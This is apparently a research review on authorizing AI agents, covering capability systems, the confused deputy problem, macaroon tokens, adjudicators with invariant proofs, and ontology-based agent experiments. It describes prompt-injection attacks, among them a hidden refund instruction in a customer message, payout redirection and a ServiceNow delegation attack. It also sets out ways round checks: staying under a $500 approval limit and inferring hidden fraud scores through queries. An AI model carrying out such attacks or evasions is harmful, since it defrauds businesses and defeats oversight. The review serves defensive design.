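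### Access lists and capabilities

Most operating systems use access control lists, which record the users of each file and what they may do with it. When a program names a file, the system looks up the user or program behind the request. Dennis and Van Horn of MIT described a different arrangement in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). They also introduced the word "capability", according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of capability systems.

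In their design, every computation has its own list of capabilities. Each one points to a single thing, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it. A payroll program might have this list:

```
1   payroll code       execute
2   timesheets         read
3   payroll report     read, write
```

The program refers to the report as number 3 on its list. It can't ask for the personnel files, because no number on the list stands for them. It can start a second program and give it read-only access to the report, a narrowing of rights that security researchers call attenuation. It can't pass on the right to change the timesheets, because it doesn't have that right itself.

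### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains why this difference matters, using an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about language feature use in (SYSX)STAT. Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license" so that it could write to that file, but the license covered every file in SYSX, including the company's billing records in (SYSX)BILL.

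A user learned the name of the billing file and gave that name to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked whether the compiler could write to files in SYSX. It could, so the debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

The compiler had permission to change that file, as the check found, but the user did not. The compiler had authority from both the user and the license, and its programmers had no way to specify which to use for each file.

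Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject any file in SYSX, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could reject (SYSX)BILL by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, and soon found that some applications needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

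In a capability system, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for his debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, so he couldn't start the attack.

### Ambient authority and the case against capabilities

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call authority "ambient" if a program uses it without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically for the right people. Keys are safer because a person has to choose one, but someone who tries every key until one fits has the same problem as the compiler. The best protection is to make the name of a thing inseparable from the right to use it.

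Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities differ in how programs refer to resources and in who may change permissions. They are responding to the objection that both are the same table, the access matrix, with access lists storing it by column and capabilities by row. They reply that the table is only a snapshot and omits both differences.

In most capability systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program that it already has a capability to reach. If nothing with access to the payroll can reach a certain program, that program can't get access to the payroll. Critics also said that capabilities couldn't be confined because a holder could pass one to anyone, but KeyKOS, an operating system Hardy worked on, enforced confinement in practice.

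Revoking access is harder because, as Miller and colleagues concede, nobody can literally take back a capability in these systems. The owner can still make access revocable by giving the recipient a capability for a small forwarding program and keeping the power to switch that program off. Doing so ends access for the recipient and everyone to whom the recipient passed the capability.

In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Gutmann (2015) objected that anyone can "demolish" myths with carefully chosen examples and solutions that needn't work in practice. Jerry Leichter, in a post quoted by Frantz (2015), complained that the paper answers criticisms by extending the capability model.

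The paper's replies also depend on an operating system or programming language that keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data. Miller and colleagues accept that the objections about confinement and revocation hold for capabilities that work like keys anyone can copy. Most tokens now proposed for AI agents are strings of data, so they are closer to copyable keys. If such a token appears in a model's input, an attacker may be able to make the model send it to someone else.

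### A refund with and without the worker's login

Suppose a support worker asks the refund agent to deal with a complaint about the $1,200 desk. The customer says one leg is scratched and asks for $150. His message also contains a hidden instruction to refund $450 on order B-2210, an old order of his for a $480 chair that has nothing wrong with it.

If the agent uses the worker's login, the shop pays the refund, because the worker may refund any online order, $450 is below the amount that needs a manager's approval, and the chair's total refunds would still be less than its price. The agent has the same problem as the compiler, because it uses the worker's authority on something the customer named.

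Restricting the agent to its user's permissions solves a different version of the problem. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries, which the agent can read but she can't. Palantir's scopes, which never exceed the user's permissions, would prevent the agent from reading the salaries when it runs under her login. They wouldn't prevent the refund on the chair, because the support worker is allowed to make it.

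Agent software often leaves this gap open by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of the agent frameworks LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex and of the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorised. In a test with a mock payment system, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A separate check against a list of verified accounts refused the same call. The "capability" in the paper's title means access to a tool, which is much broader than access to one order. CaMeL, another defence for agents, uses the word for labels on data.

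Now suppose the agent doesn't have the worker's login. When she opens the complaint, and before the model reads it, the support software creates this capability:

```
capability 1
  action    IssueRefund
  order     A-1042
  limit     $200 in total
  expires   in one hour
```

The refund tool now takes the number of a capability instead of an order:

```
IssueRefund(capability: 1, amount: 150, reason: "scratched leg")
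```

The number is only a position on this agent's own list, as in Dennis and Van Horn's design. The hidden sentence may still mislead the model, but the model has no number that refers to the chair.

| What the agent tries | With the worker's login | With the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $450 on the chair | Paid | Not possible |
| Refund $400 on the desk | Paid | Refused, over the limit |
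| Refund $150 on the desk twice | Both paid | Second refused, since the total would be $300 |
| Refund $150 on the desk the next day | Paid | Refused, expired |
| Refund $150 when the desk already has $1,100 in refunds | Refused by the price rule | Refused only if the shop keeps the price rule |
| Refund $200 on a desk with no damage | Paid | Paid |

The capability doesn't establish that the desk is scratched. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) makes the general point that holding a token doesn't show that a particular use of it follows from the original request. The capability does ensure that a customer who lies can gain no more than $200.

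Even that limit depends on the surrounding software. The control layer has to keep the running total, because an agent could reuse an old copy of a token. The order number must come from a reliable source, such as the order page where the customer was logged in when he complained. If the agent could get a capability just by naming an order, the hidden sentence could lead it to request one for the chair. And if the agent kept the worker's login for some other task, it could use that login instead of the capability.

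### How close an ontology comes

An ontology's scopes and typed actions already remove much of an agent's ambient authority. But a scope lists types of things, not individual orders. Within a scope, the control layer usually checks the user, her groups and the current state of the order, and the request for the chair passed all of these checks. Palantir's policies on individual objects can hide some orders from an account, but a company would be unlikely to rewrite them for every conversation.

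The manager's approval is the closest thing to a capability in the shop's ontology, since it covers one order and one amount and only a manager can create it. The shop could extend the idea by adding a RefundGrant object type with properties for the order, the limit, the amount used and the expiry time. IssueRefund would then take a grant instead of an order.

The grant still wouldn't be a full capability, because its key is an ordinary name. If one service account handles fifty complaints at once, a misleading email could make the agent use another customer's grant. To prevent this, the software that runs the agent should supply the key and never accept one from the model. The ontology would still check the price rule against the current order, and it could log which grant authorized each refund.

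Hardy thought that such hybrids, which added capabilities to older mechanisms, sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both approaches than the advantages. The shop's administrators would have to understand logins, scopes, preconditions and grants to work out what the agent could do.

### Tokens that a holder can weaken

A shop with several agents also needs a way to pass on part of a grant. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced a token for this purpose. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the issuer, but can't remove any. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Without the key nobody can produce the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. The shop's capability could look like this:

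```
s0 = HMAC(shop's secret, "token 881")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = IssueRefund")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "order = A-1042")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "total <= 200")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "time < 15:00")
```

The token consists of the five pieces of text and the last code, s4. The control layer has the secret, so it can repeat the calculation. It accepts the token if the result is s4 and the request satisfies every caveat.

Suppose the refund agent passes the job to a payment agent with a limit of $150. It adds the caveat "total <= 150", uses s4 as the key to compute s5, and passes on the text with s5 but not s4. The payment agent can add more caveats, but it can't remove this one, because it would then have to present s4, which it doesn't have.

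An ontology fits this scheme well because it already defines names for a company's actions, objects and properties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) notes that caveats are useful only if the service that checks them can interpret them, and that newer token schemes for agents need standard vocabularies. The control layer would check the caveats first and then the preconditions, and a refund would have to pass both.

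Macaroons have practical drawbacks. They are bearer tokens, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it unless a caveat prevents that (Hacking Distributed, 2014). Anyone who knows the secret needed to check a token can also create new ones, which makes macaroons awkward to use between companies. Biscuit, a similar token described in *Vouchsafe* (2026), uses public-key signatures instead. Madden's slides (2024) list the lack of a standard first among the reasons not to use macaroons.

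### Proposals for agents that delegate

Delegation between agents creates new confused deputy problems, because an agent without permission to do something can ask another agent that has it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that models are particularly susceptible because their training generally doesn't teach them to question a user's authority. Researchers have demonstrated an attack of this kind on ServiceNow's agents. As in Hardy's remedy for the compiler, the second agent should act with a capability that arrives with the request instead of its own login.

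OAuth is poorly suited to cases where an agent must pass on less authority than it has. As *AIP* (2026) explains, only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token, so the agent has to go back to the server for a new one.

Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use macaroons to avoid that trip to the server. Each agent adds its name and the privileges it is passing on to the token. The final check allows an action only if the user and every agent in the chain have permission for it. Narrowing a token this way was about 30 times faster than exchanging one through the server, but speed is a weak reason to switch for now, because the language model took about 10 of the 10.8 seconds that a full request averaged in their prototype.

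Other proposals focus on who delegated what. Veski and colleagues describe a 2025 design by South and colleagues that adds a delegation token to OAuth. The user signs the token, which identifies her and the agent and limits what the agent may do. In the shop, an auditor could use the token to tell whether a refund under a clerk's name came from the clerk or from her agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require that software can trace the authority at every step back to a grant by a human. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, would give agents standing permissions for routine work but limit permissions for high-stakes work to the length of the task.

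*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) provides some of the better experimental evidence. Its software issues a separate token for each tool call. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The recipient must also appear in trusted information, such as the user's request, not only in text the agent has read. Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in tasks such as banking and travel booking. The share of 949 attacks that succeeded fell from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 46% to 5% with the older GPT-4o. The share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, by 7 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3 with GPT-4o.

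These results are stronger evidence for the policy as a whole than for the tokens. The software issues a token whenever a proposed call passes its checks, so the check on the recipient probably accounts for much of the effect. Suresh and Gao also wrote the policies by hand from the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, and ran each test once. A company whose users make less predictable requests might block more legitimate work. In the shop, a similar check on order numbers would stop the refund on the chair, but it would also stop a refund for an honest customer whose order number appeared only in his email.

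None of this amounts to the system Hardy had in mind. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no framework that enforced capabilities all the way from the person who sets a task to the tool that carries it out.

### Choosing each grant

The refund for the desk is an easy case because the support software has the order and the action before the agent starts. Surapani and colleagues contrast this kind of explicit grant with a request such as "triage these tickets", which states a goal and leaves the model to work out the steps. Nobody can list the capabilities such a request needs without first doing much of the task.

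Veski and colleagues trained a small model to choose the privileges a user's request needs, and tested it on a set of 1,217 tools where no request needed more than three.

| Most privileges the system could grant | Requests that got everything they needed | Average share of granted privileges that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 40% |
| 10 | 91% | 76% |
| 60 | 97% | 95% |

With a limit of ten tools, about one request in eleven still lacks a tool it needs, and the agent doesn't need most of the tools it receives. This is far better than giving it all 1,217. But the test covered only which tools to grant, and the shop also has to choose the order, the amount and the expiry time.

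The agent could instead start with very little authority and ask for more as it works. If a person has to answer each request, Surapani and colleagues expect that person to tire and give broad "remember my approval" grants, much as Claude Code's users came to approve nearly everything. If ordinary software answers, it needs rules for which orders the agent may refund and for how much. Those rules will mostly check the user, the order and the amount, as the shop's preconditions already do.

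## Formal designs that derive an agent's permissions from an ontology

An agent's limits can be written as preconditions, scopes or capabilities. Because an ontology already describes a company's objects, processes and policies, researchers have tried to derive these rules from it instead of writing them one at a time. The idea is about twenty years older than today's agents.

### Conflicts between policies

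In the early 2000s, an agent was usually a conventional program that acted for someone across a network. Two policy languages, KAoS and Rei, used ontologies to govern such programs. KAoS came from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and Lalana Kagal developed Rei at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Both describe agents, actions and resources as classes. A policy permits, forbids or requires a class of actions for a class of agents.

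Classes let a system compare policies that use different words. Suppose one of the shop's policies lets support agents issue refunds, and another forbids software agents from making payments. If the ontology records that a refund is a kind of payment and that some support agents are software, KAoS can detect the conflict before any agent runs. It can also detect when one policy requires an action that another forbids. An administrator can resolve a conflict by giving one policy priority. In Rei, administrators write meta-policies for this purpose, such as a rule that prohibitions override permissions.

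KAoS included software to enforce its policies, while Rei's engine answered queries about what the policies allowed and left enforcement to other programs. The conflict checks in both compare policies with each other. They can't show that a series of permitted refunds on an order will total less than its price, because that depends on data that each refund changes.

### Deriving roles and invariants

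In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026), a human expert describes the domain using Basic Formal Ontology. This is a general template that separates things that persist (a patient) from the processes that happen to them (a drug test) and the roles they hold (an employee). A language model then derives the agents' roles and the system's invariants from this description and turns them into code.

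Roles come from the data that each process uses:

1. List every process in the ontology.
2. For each process, list everything it reads or writes. Sterling calls this its state footprint.
3. Group processes whose footprints substantially overlap, and create a role for each group. The role's footprint combines those of its processes.
4. Check that no role touches data its processes don't need. If one does, go back and define narrower roles.

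An agent in a role sees only the data in that role's footprint. This is a reasonable way to approach least privilege, but it can put the wrong processes together. The shop's processes might have these footprints:

| Process | Data it reads or writes |
|---|---|
| IssueRefund | Price, refunded total, approval |
| ApproveRefund | Price, refunded total, approval, complaint |
| EditPrice | Price, supplier's cost |

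IssueRefund and ApproveRefund overlap almost completely, so the procedure suggests one role for both. The refund agent could then approve its own refunds. Step 4 doesn't prevent this, because the combined role needs all of its data. If the shop wants the separation of duty that Clark and Wilson required, it has to add that rule itself.

In the formal version, the check in step 4 can't fail, because Sterling defines a role's footprint as the union of its processes' footprints, so some process always needs each item. Even a single role that covered the whole shop would pass. Sterling accepts that one agent could perform every role, and treats narrow roles as good practice rather than a logical requirement.

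Invariants have two sources. Each policy rule in the ontology contributes at least one, such as "refunds never exceed the order's price". Each precondition of a process contributes one, such as "a refund above $500 needs a manager's approval". For every invariant, the model lists the data involved. If all of that data lies within one worker's footprint, Sterling says that worker can enforce the invariant. If the data spans several workers, a central check has to enforce it.

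Leaving a rule to a worker is risky if the worker is a language model, since the rule may then be only an instruction in its prompt. The shop would do better to put every rule in the central check, because Sterling's proofs cover only the rules listed there.

### Two agents and one budget

Sterling uses a $100,000 budget to show why a central check is needed. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each agent sees only its own data, and either purchase alone fits the budget. If both agents spend at once, the total is $105,000. Database researchers call this kind of failure write skew.

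In Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, neither agent can spend money directly. Each sends a proposal to a "meta-agent", which is deterministic code despite its name. This adjudicator handles one proposal at a time:

```
adjudicate(state, action, time)
  candidate = the state that the action would produce
  for each invariant, in order
    if the candidate fails
      keep the old state
      log the action, the invariant and the reason
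      if the invariant allows an override, ask a human
      stop
  log the action as approved
  state = candidate
```

If A's proposal arrives first, the adjudicator approves it, then refuses B's because the candidate state has $105,000 of spending. If B's arrives first, the adjudicator approves B's $60,000 and refuses A's proposal. Spending stays within the budget either way, but the order of arrival decides which purchase goes ahead. A company that wants the more useful purchase to go ahead needs another rule.

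The name comes from Redux, a tool that web developers use to keep every part of a page consistent by sending all changes through one place. Sterling recommends the design for systems where agents can interfere with each other and an auditor must be able to follow every decision. If agents always work one after another in a fixed order, write skew can't occur and a simpler design may be enough.

### What the theorems say

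The invariant-preservation theorem says that if the system starts in a state that satisfies every invariant, it can never reach a state that breaks one. In symbols, slightly simplified:

```
if s₀ ⊨ I, then s ⊨ I
   for every sequence of outside inputs ω
   and every state s reachable from s₀ under ω
```

Here s₀ is the starting state, I is the list of invariants, and s ⊨ I means that state s satisfies all of them. The sequence ω contains everything the code doesn't determine, including model outputs, tool results and the order in which agents make proposals. The theorem holds for every ω, so it holds even if an agent hallucinates, follows a hidden instruction in an email, or is under an attacker's complete control.

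The proof is an induction like Clark and Wilson's. It works because the state changes only when the adjudicator approves a change, and the adjudicator does so only if the new state passes. Clark and Wilson's model requires someone to certify every procedure in advance. Sterling's adjudicator instead tests the result of each change, so the theorem holds even if the code behind an action has a bug. This is a clear advantage over preconditions that belong to a single action type. It would solve the shop's problem with EditPrice, because the adjudicator would reject any change that cut a price below the amount already refunded, even if nobody had written a test for that action.

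The disadvantage is that an invariant can test only the resulting state, not the change that produced it. Suppose the desk's refunds total $500 and an agent proposes a refund of minus $300. The new total of $200 is valid. To catch the mistake, the shop must store each refund separately and require every amount to be positive. Likewise, a rule about who may approve a refund needs a stored record of who approved it.

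By the log-integrity theorem, every decision by the adjudicator adds exactly one entry to the log, nothing else can add one, and no entry ever changes. An approval's entry contains the action and the time. The entry for a refused or escalated proposal also includes the first invariant that failed and the reason. Unlike Palantir's action log, this log would therefore include an agent's refused attempts as well as its successful refund.

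Sterling's introduction describes a log that also records the new state and a proof that it satisfies the invariants, but the formal definition of an entry includes neither. An auditor with the starting state and the code in use at the time could still rebuild each state by replaying the approved actions from the beginning.

Sterling also claims that agents can see and affect only their own slice of the data. The proof supports the limit on what agents see, since an agent's proposal can depend only on its slice and on outside inputs. For the limit on what they affect, the proof shows only that asking an agent for a proposal changes nothing. It doesn't rule out an approved action that edits data outside the agent's slice, as long as the invariants still hold.

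### The drug-test billing domain

Sterling built Agentic Redux to work out whether Arizona's Medicaid programme, AHCCCS, would pay for a urine drug test. A presumptive test is cheap and detects only broad groups of drugs, such as opioids. A definitive test identifies the specific drug and its concentration, and the rules require one to confirm a presumptive result. How many definitive tests the programme covers depends on how long the patient has gone without a positive result:

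| Time since last positive test | Definitive tests covered |
|---|---|
| 0–30 days | One every 7 days |
| 90 days or more | Three in 90 days |

In Sterling's example, a patient called David has had no positive test for more than 90 days. He takes a definitive test on 23 March, which is negative. On 26 March a presumptive test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a definitive test the same day to confirm it. The programme won't pay for this second definitive test, because the positive result has moved David to the lowest tier, which covers one definitive test every seven days, and he had one three days earlier. A biller who still has him in the 90-day tier would expect the programme to pay, since this is only his second definitive test in the period.

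Sterling divides this work among three agents. One orders lab tests and sees the clinical reasons for them, one handles billing and sees past claims, and one tracks the patient's tier. Only the adjudicator has all three sets of data. Because the regulations require a human to decide how to respond to a relapse, the system can also send a proposal to a "counselor", a person with authority over the system.

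Sterling wanted to tell people with 100% accuracy whether the programme would cover their test. The theorems don't guarantee that. If nobody has entered the opioid result yet, the stored data still puts David in the 90-day tier, and the adjudicator approves the claim. David may still get the bill, even though every invariant holds for the stored data.

### Where the guarantee ends

Sterling states that the proofs assume accurate records of outside events and working software around the adjudicator. The second assumption is easy to break. In the formal model, agents can only make proposals, and tools only supply answers. A real agent might consult a tool that sends an email or pays an invoice, and that action would take effect before the adjudicator received a proposal. A company therefore has to build complete mediation before it can rely on the theorem. Sterling also advises wrapping each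 agent in a separate governance layer, since real software has bugs.

The human counselor is another exception, because she can commit any state of the right type, even one that breaks an invariant. The log records which invariants the state fails. The extended theorem holds only if each of her changes preserves every invariant. Suppose a manager at the shop, acting as counselor, refunds $50 more than the price of a desk as a goodwill gesture. The adjudicator tests every invariant on every later candidate state, so it can't approve any other change to that order until someone repairs the total. If all orders share one state, it can't approve changes to any of them. Work also stops whenever a proposal is waiting for the counselor, so a misled agent that keeps triggering escalations could cause long delays.

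#### Who checks the invariants

The theorem guarantees only the invariants on the list, and a language model may have written that list. Sterling reports that models are good at deriving both roles and invariants, but bases this on seven problem domains and calls that a small sample. To check the result, Sterling suggests that a human expert follow the main object, such as a patient, through its life cycle and look at each step for changes that should be impossible but that no invariant blocks.

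This method looks for missing rules, so it can overlook rules that are too strict. Sterling's second domain, the disclosure of security vulnerabilities, seems to contain an example. One invariant forbids publishing a vulnerability until a patch has been released and the embargo has ended, unless the vulnerability is already public. Another makes an exception when the embargo ends without a patch. A proposal must satisfy both, so as worded the exception never takes effect, and a software maintainer can keep a vulnerability secret indefinitely by never releasing a patch. The embargo terms are configurable, so the working code may behave differently.

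The theorem still holds here, since no state breaks an invariant. A conflict check like the one in KAoS would probably find the problem only if someone had written the exception as a permission. An expert would be more likely to find it if they also tried proposals that should succeed.

The proofs need checking too. Sterling estimates that a language model generated about 90% of the appendix containing them, and says that earlier versions had errors. At least one inconsistency remains between the description of type safety as preventing a well-typed program from getting stuck and the type-safety theorem, which allows this when an agent returns nothing. The mistake doesn't affect the two main theorems, whose proofs are simple enough to follow by hand.

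A proof assistant would give stronger assurance. In *$\lambda_A$*, Liu (2026) used the proof assistant Coq to check 42 theorems about a different formal language for agents, including one showing that loops with a fixed limit always end. These theorems cover how developers assemble agents, not whether a business rule holds. Liu also derived a tool that checks agent configurations for structural mistakes. When the tool read only the configuration files, 54% of its warnings were correct, compared with 96–100% when it also read the accompanying code. Rules that look complete in a schema can thus depend on code that a reviewer of the schema alone would not see.

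### Permissions from job roles

A simpler design copies an agent's permissions from a job role. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "operational envelope" with five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties, regulations and a level of autonomy. The permitted actions come from a field in the ontology that lists what a role may approve. An agent working as an anti-money-laundering analyst may flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of report and escalate a case, but it may not approve loans or execute trades.

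This derivation gives the agent every power in the analyst's job description, even if it needs only one. Sterling's procedure instead starts from the data that each process uses. The envelope also includes rules that a monitor can't fully enforce. One, a rule about information flow, forbids the agent from ever revealing to a customer that it has reported him. Another requires the agent to eventually report every transaction above $10,000 but sets no deadline.

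Tuan and Sanyal propose testing the agent against its envelope before deployment. An agent that passes at least 95% of the tests could go into use, one that passes 80–95% would need human approval, and the system would block the rest. No agent in their pilot reached 95%. Even a 95% pass rate would allow one failure in twenty, possibly on a safety property. The tests that a model generated from the ontology also covered, on average, only 48% of a list of 125 regulatory requirements. A certificate based on such tests is useful evidence about an agent, but it doesn't replace checking each action.

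### Filtering the data before a decision

An ontology can also limit the information used to make a decision. *From Business Events to Auditable Decisions* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies part of a company's ontology for each business event, changes the copy according to the rules that apply, and makes the decision using only the changed copy. In one example, an expense claim for 42,000 yuan needs a route through the company's approvers. The system removes three of the 17 people or departments in the copy because they don't meet a condition, then finds the shortest route from the finance department to the chief financial officer among the other 14.

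The weakness is that a language model does the filtering. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to call the functions that remove the excluded approvers, but nothing forces it to call them before it looks for a route. On a test of whether two points were still connected after filtering, their model answered every question correctly. Two general models without this training scored 66% and 64%, and their errors often came from skipping the filter. The test graphs were synthetic and had only 20–30 points. If ordinary code applied the filter before the model received the data, the model couldn't skip it. The event also currently includes the rules as text, so anyone who can alter the event can alter the rules.

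Filtering is harder when an agent writes its own database queries, because nobody knows in advance what it will ask for. In 2025, Pathirage, Seneviratne and McGuinness, in *ARGOS*, proposed an ontology that describes the query as well as the database. Software breaks each SQL query into its parts and matches every table and column in it to the schema. A reasoner then looks for prohibited uses. Take this query:

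```sql
SELECT name, SUM(salary) FROM employees WHERE dept_id > 10;
```

ARGOS classifies the use of name and salary as viewing, because they appear in the result, and the use of dept_id as processing, because it only selects the rows. A company can allow one use of a column and forbid the other. This is much finer control than a gateway has when it receives the whole query as text. The response identifies the offending part of the query, so an agent could in principle correct it.

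The reasoner works only with prohibitions, so it allows anything that no policy forbids. The software converts permissions into equivalent prohibitions, but if the shop later adds a column for customers' bank details, agents may be able to read it until someone updates the policies. Pathirage and colleagues checked the design with 25 questions about what the ontology could represent and detect, and the ontology handled all of them. They didn't test the design on live agents or against attacks.

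An attacker would probably start with the difference between viewing and processing. Suppose the shop forbids its agent to view customers' fraud scores but lets it process them. The agent can ask which customers score above 80, then above 90, and so on, and work out each score without displaying one. The rule on viewing also exempts columns inside a function such as SUM, so the agent can get a customer's score by summing over that customer alone. To keep the scores secret, the shop has to forbid processing them as well, which rules out any query that mentions the column.

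## Experiments with ontologies as prompt text and as tools

Researchers who test ontologies on working agents have mostly measured whether an ontology helps an agent do its job, and few have measured whether it stops the agent from doing anything else. Two studies from 2026 use "ontology" to mean very different things. Tuan and Sanyal put an ontology into the prompt, while Zhou and colleagues turned one into the only tools an agent could use to change its records.

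### An ontology in the prompt

Tuan and Sanyal ran their experiment with Foundation AgenticOS (FAOS), a platform for business agents that Tuan developed. They wrote 50 tasks, ten for each of five industries: financial technology, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance. A task might ask what a term means, whether a business metric looks healthy or which regulation applies. The model answered each one under four conditions:

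- with no information about the industry
- with eight plain paragraphs about it, which stood in for retrieved text
- with the ontology's definitions of roles, terms, metrics and workflows
- with the same ontology, and a quality check that graded the answer afterwards

With three repetitions, that made 600 runs per model, or 1,800 for the three models. Claude Sonnet 4 was the main model. It also scored every answer from 0 to 1, using reference answers taken from the ontology. These are some of the main model's scores:

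| | No information | Plain paragraphs | Ontology | Ontology and quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over five industries | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Average for Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Task on hospital readmissions and infections | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Task on PCI-DSS levels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Task on an insurer's combined ratio | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

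The ontology was much better than nothing, but the plain paragraphs did at least as well and took up less of the prompt. Tuan and Sanyal note that they drew the paragraphs from the same material as the ontology, so the text was tidier than what a search of a company's files would usually return. For Claude, the difference between the ontology and the paragraphs wasn't statistically significant on any of the study's four measures. For Gemma 4, another of the models, the ontology beat the paragraphs on how well answers suited the agent's role. Tuan and Sanyal got a similar result when they used an ontology to generate tests for agents. The ontology-based tests covered more regulations than tests based on invented user personas, but their advantage over plain prompting and retrieved text was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

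The ontology helped most where the model had the least prior knowledge. It raised the average score by 0.29 in Vietnamese banking, compared with about 0.12 in the English-language industries. On familiar subjects it sometimes lowered the score, perhaps because the inserted definitions displaced the model's existing knowledge. The largest drop, from 1.00 to 0.42 on a question about PCI-DSS (the security standard for companies that handle payment cards), is probably mostly chance. The model scored 0.89 on the same question in the fourth condition, where it received the same ontology and the quality check didn't alter its answers. The drop on the combined ratio, which compares an insurer's claims and expenses with its premiums, is better evidence that the ontology can lower scores because it appears in both conditions.

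The results also warrant caution because no human expert checked the scoring and the reference answers came from the ontology, so the scores partly measure whether the model repeated what it had just been given. The three models included Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, and Qwen 2.5, from 2024. Newer models probably need less help with public regulations, though their training data still won't include a company's private targets and procedures.

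The study also doesn't show whether an ontology restrains an agent, because the researchers graded written answers and didn't try to prevent any actions. Its measure of "regulatory compliance" is the share of cited regulations that are the right ones, so an agent could score 1.00 and still break the law it cited. FAOS doesn't compare a model's output with the ontology. Tuan and Sanyal propose such a check but haven't built it. For the shop, their results are a reason to tell the refund agent how the company defines damage, but they aren't evidence that putting a $500 limit in the prompt will make the agent keep to it.

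Later studies have better scoring but still measure task success. *AutoOntologyBench* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks from 18 real bodies of knowledge, with software rather than a model judging the results. In one task, an agent repairs missing owner labels in a computing cluster, and the policy engine that normally enforces the labels checks the repair. Agents that organised retrieved text into a small ontology gained 6.1 percentage points of task success over retrieval alone. They scored 13.0 points below agents that received expert rules, but those rules were also the source of the correct answers. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports that ontologies improved agents' performance on three benchmarks, including one for travel planning. These results suggest that structure can help a model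 complete tasks, at least when someone fits it to the task.

### An ontology compiled into tools

Zhou and colleagues tested their tools on chemistry papers about metal–organic polyhedra, which are cage-shaped molecules. GPT-5 wrote the tools' code from the ontology, and other models then read the papers and used the tools to build the records.

The ontology supplies two kinds of rule. Hard constraints come from its formal statements, such as which types of object a link may connect and what kind of value, and how many, a property may have. The tools check these constraints and reject any call that breaks one. Soft constraints come from the ontology's plain-language comments, such as what counts as a separate synthesis or when to reuse an existing entry. They guide the model through prompts and tool descriptions, so they are prompt-level instructions even though they come from the same ontology.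 A company that compiles its ontology into tools needs to know which of its rules are hard constraints and which are soft.

In one example, the agent reads in a paper that a mixture was heated at 120 C. It calls the temperature tool with the value 120 and the unit "C". The ontology doesn't allow that unit, so the tool rejects the call and returns the two allowed units, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The agent changes the unit, tries again and succeeds.

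This kind of feedback suits accidental mistakes, where the permitted value is also the right one. It could be less helpful in the shop. If the tool explains that refunds above $500 need approval, an agent misled by a customer could request $499 instead. The shop could return a vaguer error, but that would make accidental mistakes harder for an agent to correct.

The researchers compared the records from 30 papers with 6,705 human-annotated items. Precision is the share of the system's items that were correct, recall is the share of the annotated items that the system found, and F1 combines the two.

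| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without checks and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis steps | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.572 |
| Chemicals | 1.000 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| Chemical building units | 0.762 | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| Measurements that characterise the product | 0.868 | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| All items together | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 | not given |

Every chemical the system recorded was correct, but it missed 282 of 675, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the many names papers use for the same substance. The errors on synthesis steps are more relevant to control. All 5,082 items the system recorded about these steps had gone through the tools, but 857 were wrong. The tools could check that a temperature had a number and an allowed unit, but not that it matched the paper. If a hidden sentence persuaded the agent to record 210 degrees instead of 120, the tools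 would presumably accept that too.

The last column comes from an ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see what it contributed. F1 for synthesis steps fell from 0.843 to 0.572, mainly because the agent left more records incomplete. The other categories barely changed. To switch off the feedback, Zhou and colleagues disabled code that also checked required fields, units and the order of steps, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of refusing a bad call from the benefit of explaining what was wrong with it.

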